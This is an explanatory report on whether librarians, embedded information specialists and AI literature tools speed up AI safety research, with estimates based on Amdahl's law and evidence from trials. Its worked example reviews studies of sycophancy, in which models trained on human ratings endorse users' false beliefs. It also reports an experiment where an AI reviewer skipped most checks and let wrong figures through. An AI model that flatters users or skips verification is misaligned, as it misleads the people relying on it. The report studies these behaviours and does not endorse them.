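# Do Literature Specialists and AI Research Assistants Speed Up AI Safety Research?

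## What is literature navigation, and who or what does it?

Literature navigation is finding, choosing, reading and organising published research to answer a question. Every researcher does some of it. Some hand part of it to a literature specialist, whose job is to find, select and organise published work for researchers. Others use an AI literature tool, which is software built on a language model that searches for papers, extracts data from them or summarises them with citations. It is an open question whether either kind of help speeds up research on AI safety, and especially on alignment (the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend). Most of the relevant measurements come from medicine.

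Literature navigation is most formal in medicine, where a systematic review follows a written protocol for searching, selecting and combining all relevant studies. Tsafnat, Glasziou and colleagues (2014) report in *Systematic review automation technologies* that people divide the process into 4 to 15 tasks and that it typically takes 12 to 24 months. An alignment researcher who spends an afternoon on background reading goes through much the same steps, but without the protocol.

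### The steps of literature work

One small question in alignment is whether training chat models on human ratings makes them agree with users who are wrong. Companies train chat models partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer.

The researcher first refines the question, which is still too vague to search, by deciding which models to study, what to compare them with, and what counts as agreeing. Medical reviewers settle such points with a template called PICO, for population, intervention, control and outcome. Here the population is chat models, the intervention is training on human ratings, the control is the same model before that training, and the outcome is how often the model endorses a user's false statement. PICO suits drug trials better than alignment, where the relevant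 paper may be a mathematical proof, but using it makes the researcher decide in advance what evidence would count. At this stage the researcher also looks for an existing review that has already answered the question.

The next step is to search for papers. Most papers call the behaviour "sycophancy", but *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) proposes another name, and a search for "sycophancy" alone would miss a later paper that used only the new name. Searchers therefore list synonyms and combine them, for example "sycophancy OR complacency OR flattery" together with "human feedback OR RLHF OR preference data", and run the query in more than one database.

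Citations can lead to relevant papers that don't use the searcher's terms. Backward citation searching means going through a paper's reference list, and forward citation searching means looking for later papers that cite it. Suppose a search finds Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Its references include an earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2024). Searching forward from that study leads to *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), a paper about human and AI feedback whose title does not contain the word "sycophancy". *Using citation tracking for systematic literature searching*, a protocol for a study of these methods in health research, gives the lack of universal terminology as one reason to look for efficient search approaches. That reason is stronger in alignment, which has nothing like the standard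 subject headings that indexers assign to medical papers.

Screening means deciding which of the papers found meet the criteria for inclusion. In a review of whether training on human ratings increases sycophancy, a screener would exclude the paper by Jain and colleagues, who found that models agree more with users when they have a stored profile of them. Their paper is about sycophancy, but it examines information given to the model during use rather than training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm can increase sycophancy. Their paper is harder to screen because the screener has to decide whether training for warmth counts as training on human ratings.

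From each paper that survives, someone copies out defined facts, such as sample sizes and results. This is data extraction. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human ratings and asked how often the answer that people preferred was also the more agreeable one. An extraction table for that part of the paper would look like this, with ties making up the remainder:

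| Collection of ratings | Comparisons | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 18,060 | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (users of an open website) | 12,759 | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 32,891 | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

These numbers are easy to misread. The gap covers all agreement, including agreement with users who are right, so an assistant who entered +10.6 in a column headed "sycophancy" would mislead the reader despite copying the figure correctly.

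Synthesis combines the papers' findings. Shapira and colleagues prove that light training on a reward learned from ratings increases agreement with false beliefs when, among the answers the original model would give, those that agree earn a higher average reward than those that correct the user. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common, and behaviour shifted in every configuration they tried. Bhattacharjee and colleagues find only a weak preference for agreement in the ratings, often strongest where agreement is appropriate. These results are compatible, despite seeming to conflict, because Shapira and colleagues show what training does with a bias in the ratings, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues measure how large that bias is. The bias varies widely. For example, when a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3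 in Community Alignment. Together, the papers suggest that training on ratings can make models agree with users who are wrong, and that the risk depends on who rates the answers and what they are asked to judge.

The last step is watching for new work. Bhattacharjee and colleagues dated their paper 14 October 2026, so a researcher who stopped looking in September would have found the proof but missed its main qualification. Researchers usually avoid this by setting up an alert, a saved search that a database reruns at intervals, sending them any new results.

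### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a search has gone. Recall, which medical researchers also call sensitivity, is the share of all relevant papers that the search finds. Precision is the share of the papers found that are relevant.

Suppose 50 relevant papers exist, and a search returns 80 papers, of which 30 are relevant. Recall is 30/50, or 60%, and precision is 30/80, or 37.5%. The searcher has missed 20 relevant papers and must reject 50 irrelevant ones. If the searcher added synonyms, the search might return 2,000 papers, of which 48 are relevant. Recall would rise to 96%, but precision would fall to 2.4%, and the searcher would have to reject 1,952 papers.

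Systematic reviewers accept low precision in exchange for high recall because missing studies can bias a review. Tsafnat and colleagues describe searches that aim for perfect recall at a precision as low as 0.3%, or more than 300 papers screened for each one kept. In *Systematic reviews need systematic searchers*, McGowan and Sampson (2005) warn that search errors can leave a review with a skewed or incomplete body of evidence. If easy-to-find studies report larger effects than hard-to-find ones, a review built on the easy ones will overstate the effect, however carefully the team handles the later steps.

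A researcher starting a project may need only a fraction of the relevant papers. Someone planning an experiment on sycophancy, for example, might need ten out of 50: the standard definitions, the best test sets, the nearest earlier experiment and the strongest criticism of it. That is a recall of 20%, which is too low for a systematic review but may be plenty for this purpose. However, neither recall nor precision measures whether those are the right ten. Missing a minor replication would not matter, but a researcher who missed a paper reporting the same experiment could waste months repeating it.

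Recall is also hard to measure in practice, because nobody doing a real search knows how many relevant papers exist. People have to guess, and they can be far off. In a 1985 study of legal document retrieval by David Blair and M. E. Maron, the searchers believed they had found over 75% of the relevant documents when they had found about 20%.

### The people who do this work

A reference librarian takes questions from any library visitor and usually provides sources, leaving the conclusions to the person who asked. An information specialist on a review team has a larger role. According to *Designing a framework for curriculum building in systematic review competencies for librarians*, the *Cochrane Handbook*, the standard manual for medical reviews, advises authors to work closely with an experienced librarian from the start of the protocol. *Roles for librarians in systematic reviews* (Spencer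 and Eldredge, 2018) reviewed 310 articles, chapters and conference papers and identified 18 roles, including planning, formulating the question and peer review as well as searching.

An informationist is a librarian with subject training who works as a member of a research or clinical team. A research assistant also belongs to the team but usually knows the subject and has little training in search. Research assistants often do the screening and extraction.

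Writers of field summaries serve readers they may never meet. Medicine has whole publications of summaries, such as *ACP Journal Club*, which condenses new clinical studies for doctors. In the more recent AI Search Evidence Wiki, the librarian Aaron Tay collects claims about AI search tools and links each to its sources. One summary can save time for thousands of readers, but its author cannot ask any of them what they need to know.

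### The reference interview

Asking for information is itself a skill. In what librarians call the reference interview, they talk with a client to turn a vague request into a searchable question. The classic account is Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968). Taylor recorded 60- to 90-minute interviews with librarians and information specialists, most of whose clients wanted help with substantive problems.

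Taylor distinguished four levels of need. A need begins as a dissatisfaction that the person cannot put into words. It becomes a rambling description in their head, then a formal statement of the question, and finally the request they make to the librarian. Taylor called this last level the "compromised" need, because people trim their question to fit what they imagine the library can supply. The librarian's job is to work back from the request to the formal statement, or further if possible, and build the search from there.

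What people first ask for can differ considerably from what they need. One person asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* and turned out to need material for a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. Another wanted to check whether a certain place existed and ended up needing a search for information on rat repellents.

To get from one to the other, the librarians tried to establish five things:

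- the subject and its limits
- why the person wants the information
- the person's background
- how the question fits the way the collection is organised
- what sort of answer the person will accept

Taylor thought the second was probably the most important, since people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they want it. One librarian said that putting the request in writing did not help much, because writing gives no feedback.

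An alignment researcher might ask a librarian for "anything on sycophancy". If the librarian asked what it was for, the researcher might explain that they are about to hire people to rate answers and are worried about the instructions the raters will get. The librarian would then look for evidence on whether rating instructions affect how often people prefer an answer that endorses a false claim. They would put a paper comparing several collections of ratings, like that of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at the top of the reading list and leave out most papers that only show sycophancy exists.

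Subject knowledge seems to matter in these conversations. One specialist told Taylor that a person with a technical background would handle a technical subject in less than half the time. This was a practitioner's impression, and Taylor noted that no quantitative data on the process existed. It was also an early form of the argument for putting subject-trained librarians inside research teams.

### The origin of the informationist

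The word "informationist" dates from 2000, when Davidoff and Florance published *The Informationist*, an editorial in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They observed that doctors mostly neither searched the literature themselves nor asked anyone else to, so many questions about patients went unanswered even when published evidence could have settled them. The evidence was scattered across thousands of journals and books, search systems were clumsy, and searching for a single case could take an hour or more. They argued that expecting doctors to do these searches made no more sense than expecting them to perform their own laboratory tests and scans.

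About thirty years earlier, the medical librarian Gertrude Lamb had begun sending librarians to hospital wards, where they joined the rounds, helped doctors sharpen their questions and came back with answers, usually within a day. Davidoff and Florance wanted to make this work a profession, with training in both medicine and information science, supervised practice, national accreditation and pay on the same basis as other health specialists. They also wanted pilot projects with careful evaluation, and said the idea should be abandoned if no significant benefit appeared.

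The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main medical research agency, took up the idea quickly, although its library had spent the 1990s trying to make researchers self-sufficient. In The NIH Catalyst's *An Exit Interview with NIH Library Director Suzanne Grefsheim*, Grefsheim recalls arriving in 1992 with that aim and meeting some resistance from users accustomed to having librarians search for them. Once researchers had the journals and databases on their own computers, the librarians needed a new way to reach them, which led to the informationist programme in 2001.

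*Inquiring Informationists* (Robison, Ryan and Cooper, 2009) describes a programme that had grown to 14 informationists working with over 40 groups, with each informationist serving between one and six. All had degrees in library science, and about half also had a degree or work experience in science or medicine. They searched databases, set up weekly alerts, taught classes, found possible collaborators and learned specialised software. Some had a desk in the group's own area. One, who was also a nurse, sat with clinical staff at the computers on their unit.

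The model then spread to universities with help from the National Library of Medicine, part of NIH. Florance (2013), in *Informationist Careers for Librarians*, reports that the library paid for nine people to train as informationists through a fellowship that ran from 2003 to 2008. In 2010 it launched grants that let existing research projects add an informationist, and the eight awards placed 15 librarians in teams at six universities. Each team had to evaluate what the informationist added. By then the role had moved well beyond the hospital ward, to projects on cochlear implants and the causes of cancer pain. This later form, a librarian inside a research team, is the closer model for an alignment group.

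### The kinds of AI tool

The types of AI literature tool correspond roughly to the steps of the human work. Semantic search tools match a query to papers by meaning, so the user does not have to guess which words the papers use. A query about chatbots that tell people what they want to hear could find papers on sycophancy as well as papers on complacency. Elicit, a commercial service, searches 138 million papers this way, and Asta, from the Allen Institute for AI, does something similar with over 215 million.

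Citation mapping tools automate the backward and forward steps. In ResearchRabbit, the user supplies a "seed" paper and gets a map of connected work.

Extraction tools pull specified facts out of many papers at once, typically into a table. Elicit advertises extracting up to 20,000 data points at a time. Google's NotebookLM works on a smaller scale, answering questions from documents the user uploads and linking each answer to the passage behind it. MIDAS's *Literature Review with AI*, a University of Michigan guide, notes that the program cannot detect which papers the user left out.

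Deep research agents combine these functions. They search and read repeatedly on their own, then write a cited report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity sell them, and MIDAS compares their way of working to a skilled research assistant's. The categories overlap more each year. Elicit, for example, now has search, extraction, a research agent and a feature for keeping up with new papers.

Some of these products include a rudimentary reference interview. Undermind, a search agent for scientific papers, asks the user follow-up questions before it starts. With many others, the user has to refine the request alone. MIDAS gives "Tell me about fNIRS and pain" as an example of a poor request (fNIRS measures brain activity with infrared light). The better version asks which fNIRS biomarkers researchers have linked to changes in chronic pain during mindfulness-based treatment, and limits the search to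 studies published after 2018. To write that, the user already has to know to focus on biomarkers, mindfulness and recent studies, which is much of what a librarian would find out in an interview.

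## How much can faster literature work speed up research, and how is that measured?

A speed-up is the time a job takes without help divided by the time it takes with help, at equal quality. Someone who uses a tool to finish a two-hour search in 30 minutes has a speed-up of 4 on the search. The speed-up on the whole project is much smaller, because the researcher still has to run the experiments, analyse the results and write them up.

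### The ceiling

Suppose a project takes 100 working days, including 20 days of literature work. If that work becomes four times faster, it takes five days instead of 20, and the project takes 85 days. The project speeds up by a factor of 100/85, or about 1.18. If literature work took no time, the project would still take 80 days, a speed-up of 1.25.

In general, if literature work takes a share p of research time and becomes s times faster, then:

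speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term (1 − p) is the work that stays the same, and p/s is the shortened literature work. However large s becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − p). This is Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that the part of a program that cannot run in parallel limits the gain from adding processors.

Researchers now often apply the law to AI. In *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), AI agents take the place of the processors, and the share of a task that needs new human thinking limits the speedup. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) applies the law to hardware design. If engineers spend a fifth of their time producing candidate designs, a tool that does this 20 times faster speeds up the whole job by a factor of only 1.235. In the 100-day project, replacing a tool that is four times faster than a person with one that is 20 times faster would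 save only four more days.

The law assumes that the steps happen one after another. A researcher who leaves a deep research agent running during an experiment can finish sooner than the law predicts.

### The cost of checking

The researcher also has to check what a tool or a specialist delivers. Let v be this verification cost, as a share of the original literature time. The formula becomes:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p(1/s + v))

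If v is 0.25, the 20 days of literature work become five days of assisted work and five days of checking. The project takes 90 days, and the speed-up falls from 1.18 to 1.11. If checking took more than 15 days, the tool would slow the project down. Even an instant tool would only bring the project down to 85 days, because the five days of checking would remain.

Other kinds of professional work suggest that a quarter is plausible. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark tests models on tasks from many occupations, and OpenAI announced that models could do them roughly 100 times faster than experts, a figure that leaves out the time needed to review the output. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes, or 27% as long, to review one. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that GPT-5 speeds up these tasks by a factor of at most 3.6 if an expert reviews every output. The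 factor could be as low as 1.1 if the expert redoes every unsatisfactory output from scratch.

In literature work, v depends on what needs checking. A researcher can confirm in a minute that a study had 300 participants if the tool links to the passage, but has to search again to check a claim that nobody has run a certain experiment.

More accurate tools reduce checking time, but more slowly than one might expect. In Lijo's mathematical model, a worker searches for an error as they would for a lost object, and stops when more searching isn't worth the time. Each tenfold drop in the error rate saves the same amount of checking time. If finding an error takes five minutes on average, going from 10% of outputs wrong to 1% saves about 12 minutes per output, and going from 1% to 0.1% saves another 12. This continues until the tool is reliable enough for the worker to stop checking.

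People can also save time by checking less than they should. Lijo tested this with an AI model that reviewed short financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the model the true error rate, it caught every wrong figure. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. Under the experiment's assumed times, the model saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of later work. The experiment had no human reviewers, but a hurried researcher faces the same temptation to skip checks, and a study that timed only the initial task would count this as a speed-up.

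### How much research time goes on literature

Tenopir, King and colleagues (2015) surveyed faculty at five US universities in 2012. Respondents read 20.66 articles a month on average and spent 32 minutes on each. That comes to about 132 hours a year, or 7% of a 2,000-hour working year, not counting searching, books and reports. Academics' reading can reach about 450 hours a year, or 22%, when they also count books and other publications.

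These figures rely on memory, predate AI literature tools and describe professors, who also teach. They also count reading that a researcher cannot delegate. Extending a proof, for example, requires more understanding than a summary gives. For an experimental project, a realistic p is probably between 0.07 and 0.25, so the 0.2 used above is towards the high end. The table shows how much the choice of p matters. The shares in its last two rows are assumptions.

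| Type of work | p | Four times faster | Four times faster, with v = 0.25 | Instant, no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project with article reading only | 0.07 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| Project in the example | 0.20 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Project with heavy reading | 0.30 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| Systematic review | 0.90 | 3.08 | 1.82 | 10 |

A systematic review consists almost entirely of literature work, so speeding up that work shortens a review far more than an experiment. This difference matters when applying medical evidence to alignment, because help that cuts a review's time by 45% would cut the example project's time by only 10%.

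Researchers may also use some of the time a tool saves to read more. The number of articles that US researchers read fell in 2012 for the first time since the surveys began in 1977, and Tenopir told Scientific American that people had probably run out of time to read more.

This makes the gain harder to define. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before they had AI from the speed-up on the tasks they choose once they have it. Amdahl's law gives the first, which was 1.11 in the example with checking. If the researcher keeps spending a fifth of the time on literature and gets twice as much done in it, the second is 1.2, because the same work would take 1.2 times as long without help. METR argues that if people divide their time sensibly, the gain in the value of their work lies between the two figures.

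The gap widens when AI makes some tasks very quick. METR calls work "Cadillac tasks" if people do it only because AI has made it quick, such as summarising 300 papers for a project that needed ten. For similar reasons, the research group Epoch AI estimated how long engineers' AI-assisted output would have taken without AI, but treats that estimate as an upper bound on the time saved.

### Avoiding work that someone has already done

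Amdahl's law gives the speedup for a fixed project. But literature work can also change which project a researcher does, by showing that someone has already answered the question or that a method has failed. This can save all the time the original project would have taken.

A well-known example comes from mathematics. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that records which are still open. On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted that GPT-5 Pro was "superhuman at literature search". The model had found a 20-year-old solution to problem 339, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. The mathematician Mark Sellke then reported ten such finds among problems listed as open, and partial progress on eleven more.

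Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into a post claiming that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder observed that the wording made it sound as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself. eWeek reports that Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. On the website, "open" meant only that Bloom did not know of a solution. Weil deleted the post.

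Finding existing answers is the purpose of a literature search, and in these cases the specialist who kept the list had missed them. Some of the criticism therefore went too far, such as the complaint by Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". A mathematician who had begun work on problem 339 could have spent months on a question that was already settled. Models have since solved Erdős problems themselves, as well as finding published solutions. Physics World describes how a user solved problem 1196 by prompting a language model directly, and quotes an AI engineer who still lists literature search among the models' proven strengths.

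The ten finds are not enough to calculate GPT-5's recall, because nobody knew how many other problems on the list also had published solutions. A researcher can read a paper that a tool finds to check whether it answers the question, but learns much less when the tool finds nothing.

An extra literature search is worth doing if it saves more time on average than it takes. Suppose a researcher is about to start a 26-week project, and there is a 5% chance that someone has already published the result in a paper the researcher has missed. An extra search takes two working days and would find such a paper 60% of the time. The expected saving is 0.05 × 0.6 × 26 weeks, or about four working days, which leaves an average gain of about two days after subtracting the search time. About one search in 33 would find such a paper and save the 26 weeks, while the rest would find nothing.

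These inputs are invented, and the result depends most on the chance of duplication. If that chance is below 2.6%, the search takes more time than it saves. At 20%, the net gain is nearly 14 days, slightly more than the 13 days that a speed-up of 1.11 would save on the same project. The calculation probably overstates the loss from an exact duplicate, because the researcher might find the earlier paper halfway through, and a second study can be a useful replication. But it leaves out partial overlaps. A paper showing that one of five planned experiments has already failed could save several weeks, even though the project would continue.

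### What each measure hides

The most direct way to measure a speedup is to randomly assign people to work with or without help and time them. But people can finish faster by doing worse work. In a trial by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that Lijo reanalyses, management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right.

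To account for errors, Lijo calculates how much time each one can take to fix before the help no longer saves time overall. This limit is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the error rate. For the consultants, it is 11.5 minutes divided by 0.245, or about 47 minutes. AI was worth using on that problem only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that. A false claim in a literature summary would waste far more time if it led a team to run the wrong experiment.

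Another approach is to fix the time and compare quality. This suits literature work, because a search has no natural end. One could give two groups of researchers four hours each to prepare a reading list on sycophancy, then have experts score the lists without knowing which group made them. The result depends heavily on the scoring, though. A polished list that omits the most important paper could still get high marks if the experts had overlooked that paper too.

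Counting completed projects comes closer to measuring what research groups want, and it can give a very different result from counting smaller units of work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Adopting the full range of tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects people worked on by 50%, and the number of finished releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people, such as reviewing code. The study was observational and could judge quality only indirectly, but the pattern is consistent with Amdahl's law.

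Projects also take months and differ in size and worth. Citations partly reflect worth, but they take years to accumulate and depend on the author's fame and the size of the field. A project that someone rightly abandoned adds to neither the project count nor the citations. If a librarian finds a paper that makes a planned study pointless, the team's output for that month may even fall.

### Self-report and METR's trials

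The easiest way to measure time saved is to ask people. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) is the best-known evidence against relying on their answers. In this trial, 16 software developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had cut their time by about 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

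The size of the slowdown is less certain than the fact that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed. Lijo's reanalysis found a slowdown of 19% on a typical task but 24% in total hours. A stricter method for small samples gave an interval that just included zero. The data were also consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than that AI slows developers down.

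The trial tested coding, but there is reason to expect similar mistakes in literature work. The legal searchers in Blair and Maron's study, for example, greatly overestimated their own recall. When a researcher misses a paper, nothing alerts them the way a crash alerts a developer.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the following February that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR also judged the data unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. Lowering the pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made developers more reluctant. The trial therefore tended to miss the developers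 and tasks that AI would have helped most. METR thought AI was probably helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but could not tell how much more.

Self-reported gains from AI have meanwhile grown. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR (2026) ran from February to April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times faster with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

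In autumn 2026 METR tried to measure the effect of AI assistance on the AI developer Anthropic as a whole. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot fully check these results because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The figures cover all of Anthropic's AI development, so they cannot isolate the effect of faster literature work.

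The newest trial gave everyone AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. That figure is the gain from using a newer model, and the trial did not compare either group with people working without AI.

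## Do librarians and embedded information specialists save time or improve research?

The most direct evidence on whether librarians save time is a randomised trial with family doctors in Ontario. McGowan, Hogg and colleagues (2008), in *Just-in-Time Information Improved Decision-Making in Primary Care*, gave 88 clinicians, 82 of them physicians, handheld devices for sending questions to a librarian during patient visits. The librarian looked for one high-quality source, or two if the evidence conflicted, and sent back the relevant information, usually quickly enough that the patient could wait for it.

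The clinicians sent 1,889 questions in about six months. Each question had a 75% chance of being randomly assigned to receive an answer. The software withheld 472 answers, and in each case the clinician learned within a minute that none was coming. Librarians researched every question without knowing which answers the software would block. Each clinician had questions in both groups, so differences between clinicians are unlikely to explain the results. The clinicians had also used the service for a year before the trial, which gave the novelty time to wear off.

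Librarians took an average of 13.68 minutes per question (95% confidence interval 13.38 to 13.98), while clinicians who searched for themselves took 20.29 minutes (18.72 to 21.86). The day after each question, the clinicians rated how the information had affected their decision. A "highly positive" rating meant that the information had improved the decision, taught them something or reminded them of something they had forgotten.

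| Clinician's rating | Librarian's answer sent (1,417) | Librarian's answer withheld (472) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly positive | 63% | 14.9% |
| Moderately positive | 17% | 5.9% |
| No impact | 7.8% | 24.8% |
| Too little or no information | 5.6% | 43.4% |
| Other negative ratings | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| No rating | 4.4% | 9.5% |

### Whose time the service saved

On these figures, librarians were about a third faster than clinicians. But the clinicians tried to find an answer to only 40.5% of the withheld questions. They did nothing about another 25.4%, and for most of the rest they took another step, such as asking a colleague or ordering a test. They therefore spent an average of about 8.2 minutes (0.405 × 20.29) searching per withheld question. The service used 13.7 minutes of a librarian's time to save about 8.2 minutes of a clinician's, so total labour went up.

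Even the clinicians did not gain much time. The 1,417 answers saved them about 194 hours of searching, or 2.2 hours each over six months. That estimate doesn't account for the time they spent typing questions, reading replies, and doing any further searching. Clinicians reported needing no other resources for only 59.6% of the questions that librarians answered.

The service can save money because librarians earn less than physicians. McGowan and colleagues put the salary cost of 15 minutes at $7.15 for a librarian and $20.75 to $27.69 for a physician. At those rates, each question used about $6.50 of librarian time and saved $11 to $15 of physician time. A service with these timings reduces salary costs only if the client's time costs at least 1.7 times as much as the librarian's. An alignment group could compare this ratio with its own payroll.

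That calculation assumes that the librarians were always busy. The service employed the equivalent of 2.26 full-time staff, and answering 1,889 questions would have taken them about 431 hours, or a fifth of their working time over six months. If they did no other work, each question cost about $34 in salaries, more than the value of the physician time it saved. A service that promises answers within minutes has to pay staff to wait for questions, but a research group that can wait until the next day for answers avoids this expense.

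### What the extra answers were worth

The stronger argument for the service is that it answered questions that would otherwise have gone unanswered. One way to account for this is to compare the time spent per highly rated answer, which was about 22 minutes for librarians and about 55 for clinicians working alone. By that measure, the service was 2.5 times as productive.

The ratings behind this figure have two weaknesses. Clinicians knew whether they had received an answer when they filled in the survey, and after a year of using the service they may have been annoyed to lose it. They also rated withheld questions that they had never tried to answer themselves. Almost all the negative ratings in that group were for "too little or no information", as one would expect from someone who hadn't looked. McGowan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' own searching was unproductive, but the ratings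 don't distinguish between clinicians who searched poorly and those who didn't search.

A fairer comparison would count only the roughly 191 withheld questions that clinicians tried to answer. If all 70 highly positive ratings in the withheld group came from those questions, clinicians rated 37% of their own searches highly, compared with 63% for the librarians. The librarians would still be well ahead, but by much less than in the headline figures.

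The clinicians' search times also come from memory, whereas the system timed the librarians automatically. These recalled times are plausible, though. *The application of foraging theory to the information searching behaviour*, a study of general practitioners, found that a complete search took 17.7 minutes on average. Successful searches took 16.2 minutes and unsuccessful ones 30.3.

It is less clear that librarians are faster than someone who knows the subject, has a good search tool and isn't seeing patients. *Clinicians' perceptions of usefulness of the PubMed4Hh mobile device application* describes a comparison on 166 clinical questions at NIH. A librarian working alongside the clinicians answered 128 of them. A postdoctoral researcher in an office, using a search tool for the medical database PubMed, answered 129 in similar time. The librarian answered 34 questions that the researcher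 couldn't and missed 35 that the researcher answered, so together they answered all but three.

The Ontario questions were also much easier than most research questions. McGowan and colleagues had trained the clinicians to send only questions that a librarian could answer within 20 minutes, and the service turned away questions that needed in-depth research. About 85% of the questions were of the simplest type. The service could accept a question like "Does this drug help patients with this condition?", but probably not "Has anyone shown that changing the instructions to raters reduces sycophancy?", because a librarian would have to read several papers closely and might never be sure that the answer was no. The trial is therefore better evidence about quick factual queries than about background reading for an alignment project.

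### Librarians can lead people to search more

The Ontario trial did not measure whether having a librarian changes how much people search or how many questions they ask. Other studies suggest having one can increase both.

*Clinical Informatics Consult Service Positively Affects Some Clinical Decisions in the ICU* (Kelson, 2009) summarises a randomised trial of the service by Mulvaney and colleagues in four intensive care units at a US university hospital. The service was slower and more thorough than the Ontario one, and closer to what a researcher might want. Librarians took between half a day and seven days to supply their search strategy, a selection of full articles, and a written synthesis and critique of the research. The researchers randomly assigned each of the clinicians' 299 valid requests to receive this package or nothing.

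The two groups' reports did not differ significantly on the immediate impact of the information, the number of articles read or how often clinicians consulted colleagues. Clinicians who got the librarians' package were more satisfied and thought the information more likely to be useful in future. They were also more likely to report choosing a different or new treatment, the only listed clinical action that differed significantly between the groups. Evaluation forms came back for only 226 requests, and Kelson points out that the trial's report includes no sample size calculation, so the trial may have been too small to detect real effects.

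The most surprising result was that more clinicians reported doing their own searches with the service (70.2%) than without it (36.8%). Kelson notes that the reasons are unclear. A good synthesis may have made clinicians curious about something it mentioned, which would be a benefit. They may also have been checking the librarian's work, in which case the service created extra work for them. Either way, the service did not free up clinicians' search time as a manager might have expected.

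*Evaluating the impact of clinical librarians on clinical questions during inpatient rounds* (Brian, Orlov and colleagues, 2018) found a similar increase in questions. An observer followed hospital teams on their rounds for 25 days with a librarian present and 25 days without. The median number of clinical questions rose from three a day to five, and the number answered rose from two to three. Teams spent more than twice as long discussing questions, but this added only about two minutes a day. Time per patient hardly changed, at 11.8 minutes with the librarian and 11.7 without.

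The questions were also more complete when a librarian was present. A librarian who did not know which days the questions came from scored each day's best question on how fully it specified the patient, treatment, comparison and outcome. The average score was 6.3 out of 12 on days with a librarian present and 2.6 on days without one. The days were not randomly assigned, and the score doesn't measure whether a question was important, though it is easier to search for the answer to a well-specified question.

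The librarian's physical presence seems to have mattered. Team members could also send questions by email or through an online form, but only five of the study's 203 questions came by email, and none came through the form. The librarian had previously been available to all staff by phone and email, and few had used the service. An alignment group might therefore benefit far less from giving its researchers a librarian's email address than from bringing the librarian to its weekly meetings.

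Asking more questions does not save time in the short run. It might save time later by helping people avoid unnecessary work, but none of these hospital studies could have measured that.

### Evidence from research teams

Evidence on services to researchers is much weaker. A systematic review, *Effects of librarian-provided services in healthcare settings* (2014), searched five databases for studies published up to June 2013 and found 22, none of them on services provided directly to researchers. Fifteen tested whether librarians could teach trainees to search. The few studies of services to clinicians suggested that librarians saved them time, and in two studies patients had shorter hospital stays when their doctors requested a literature search.

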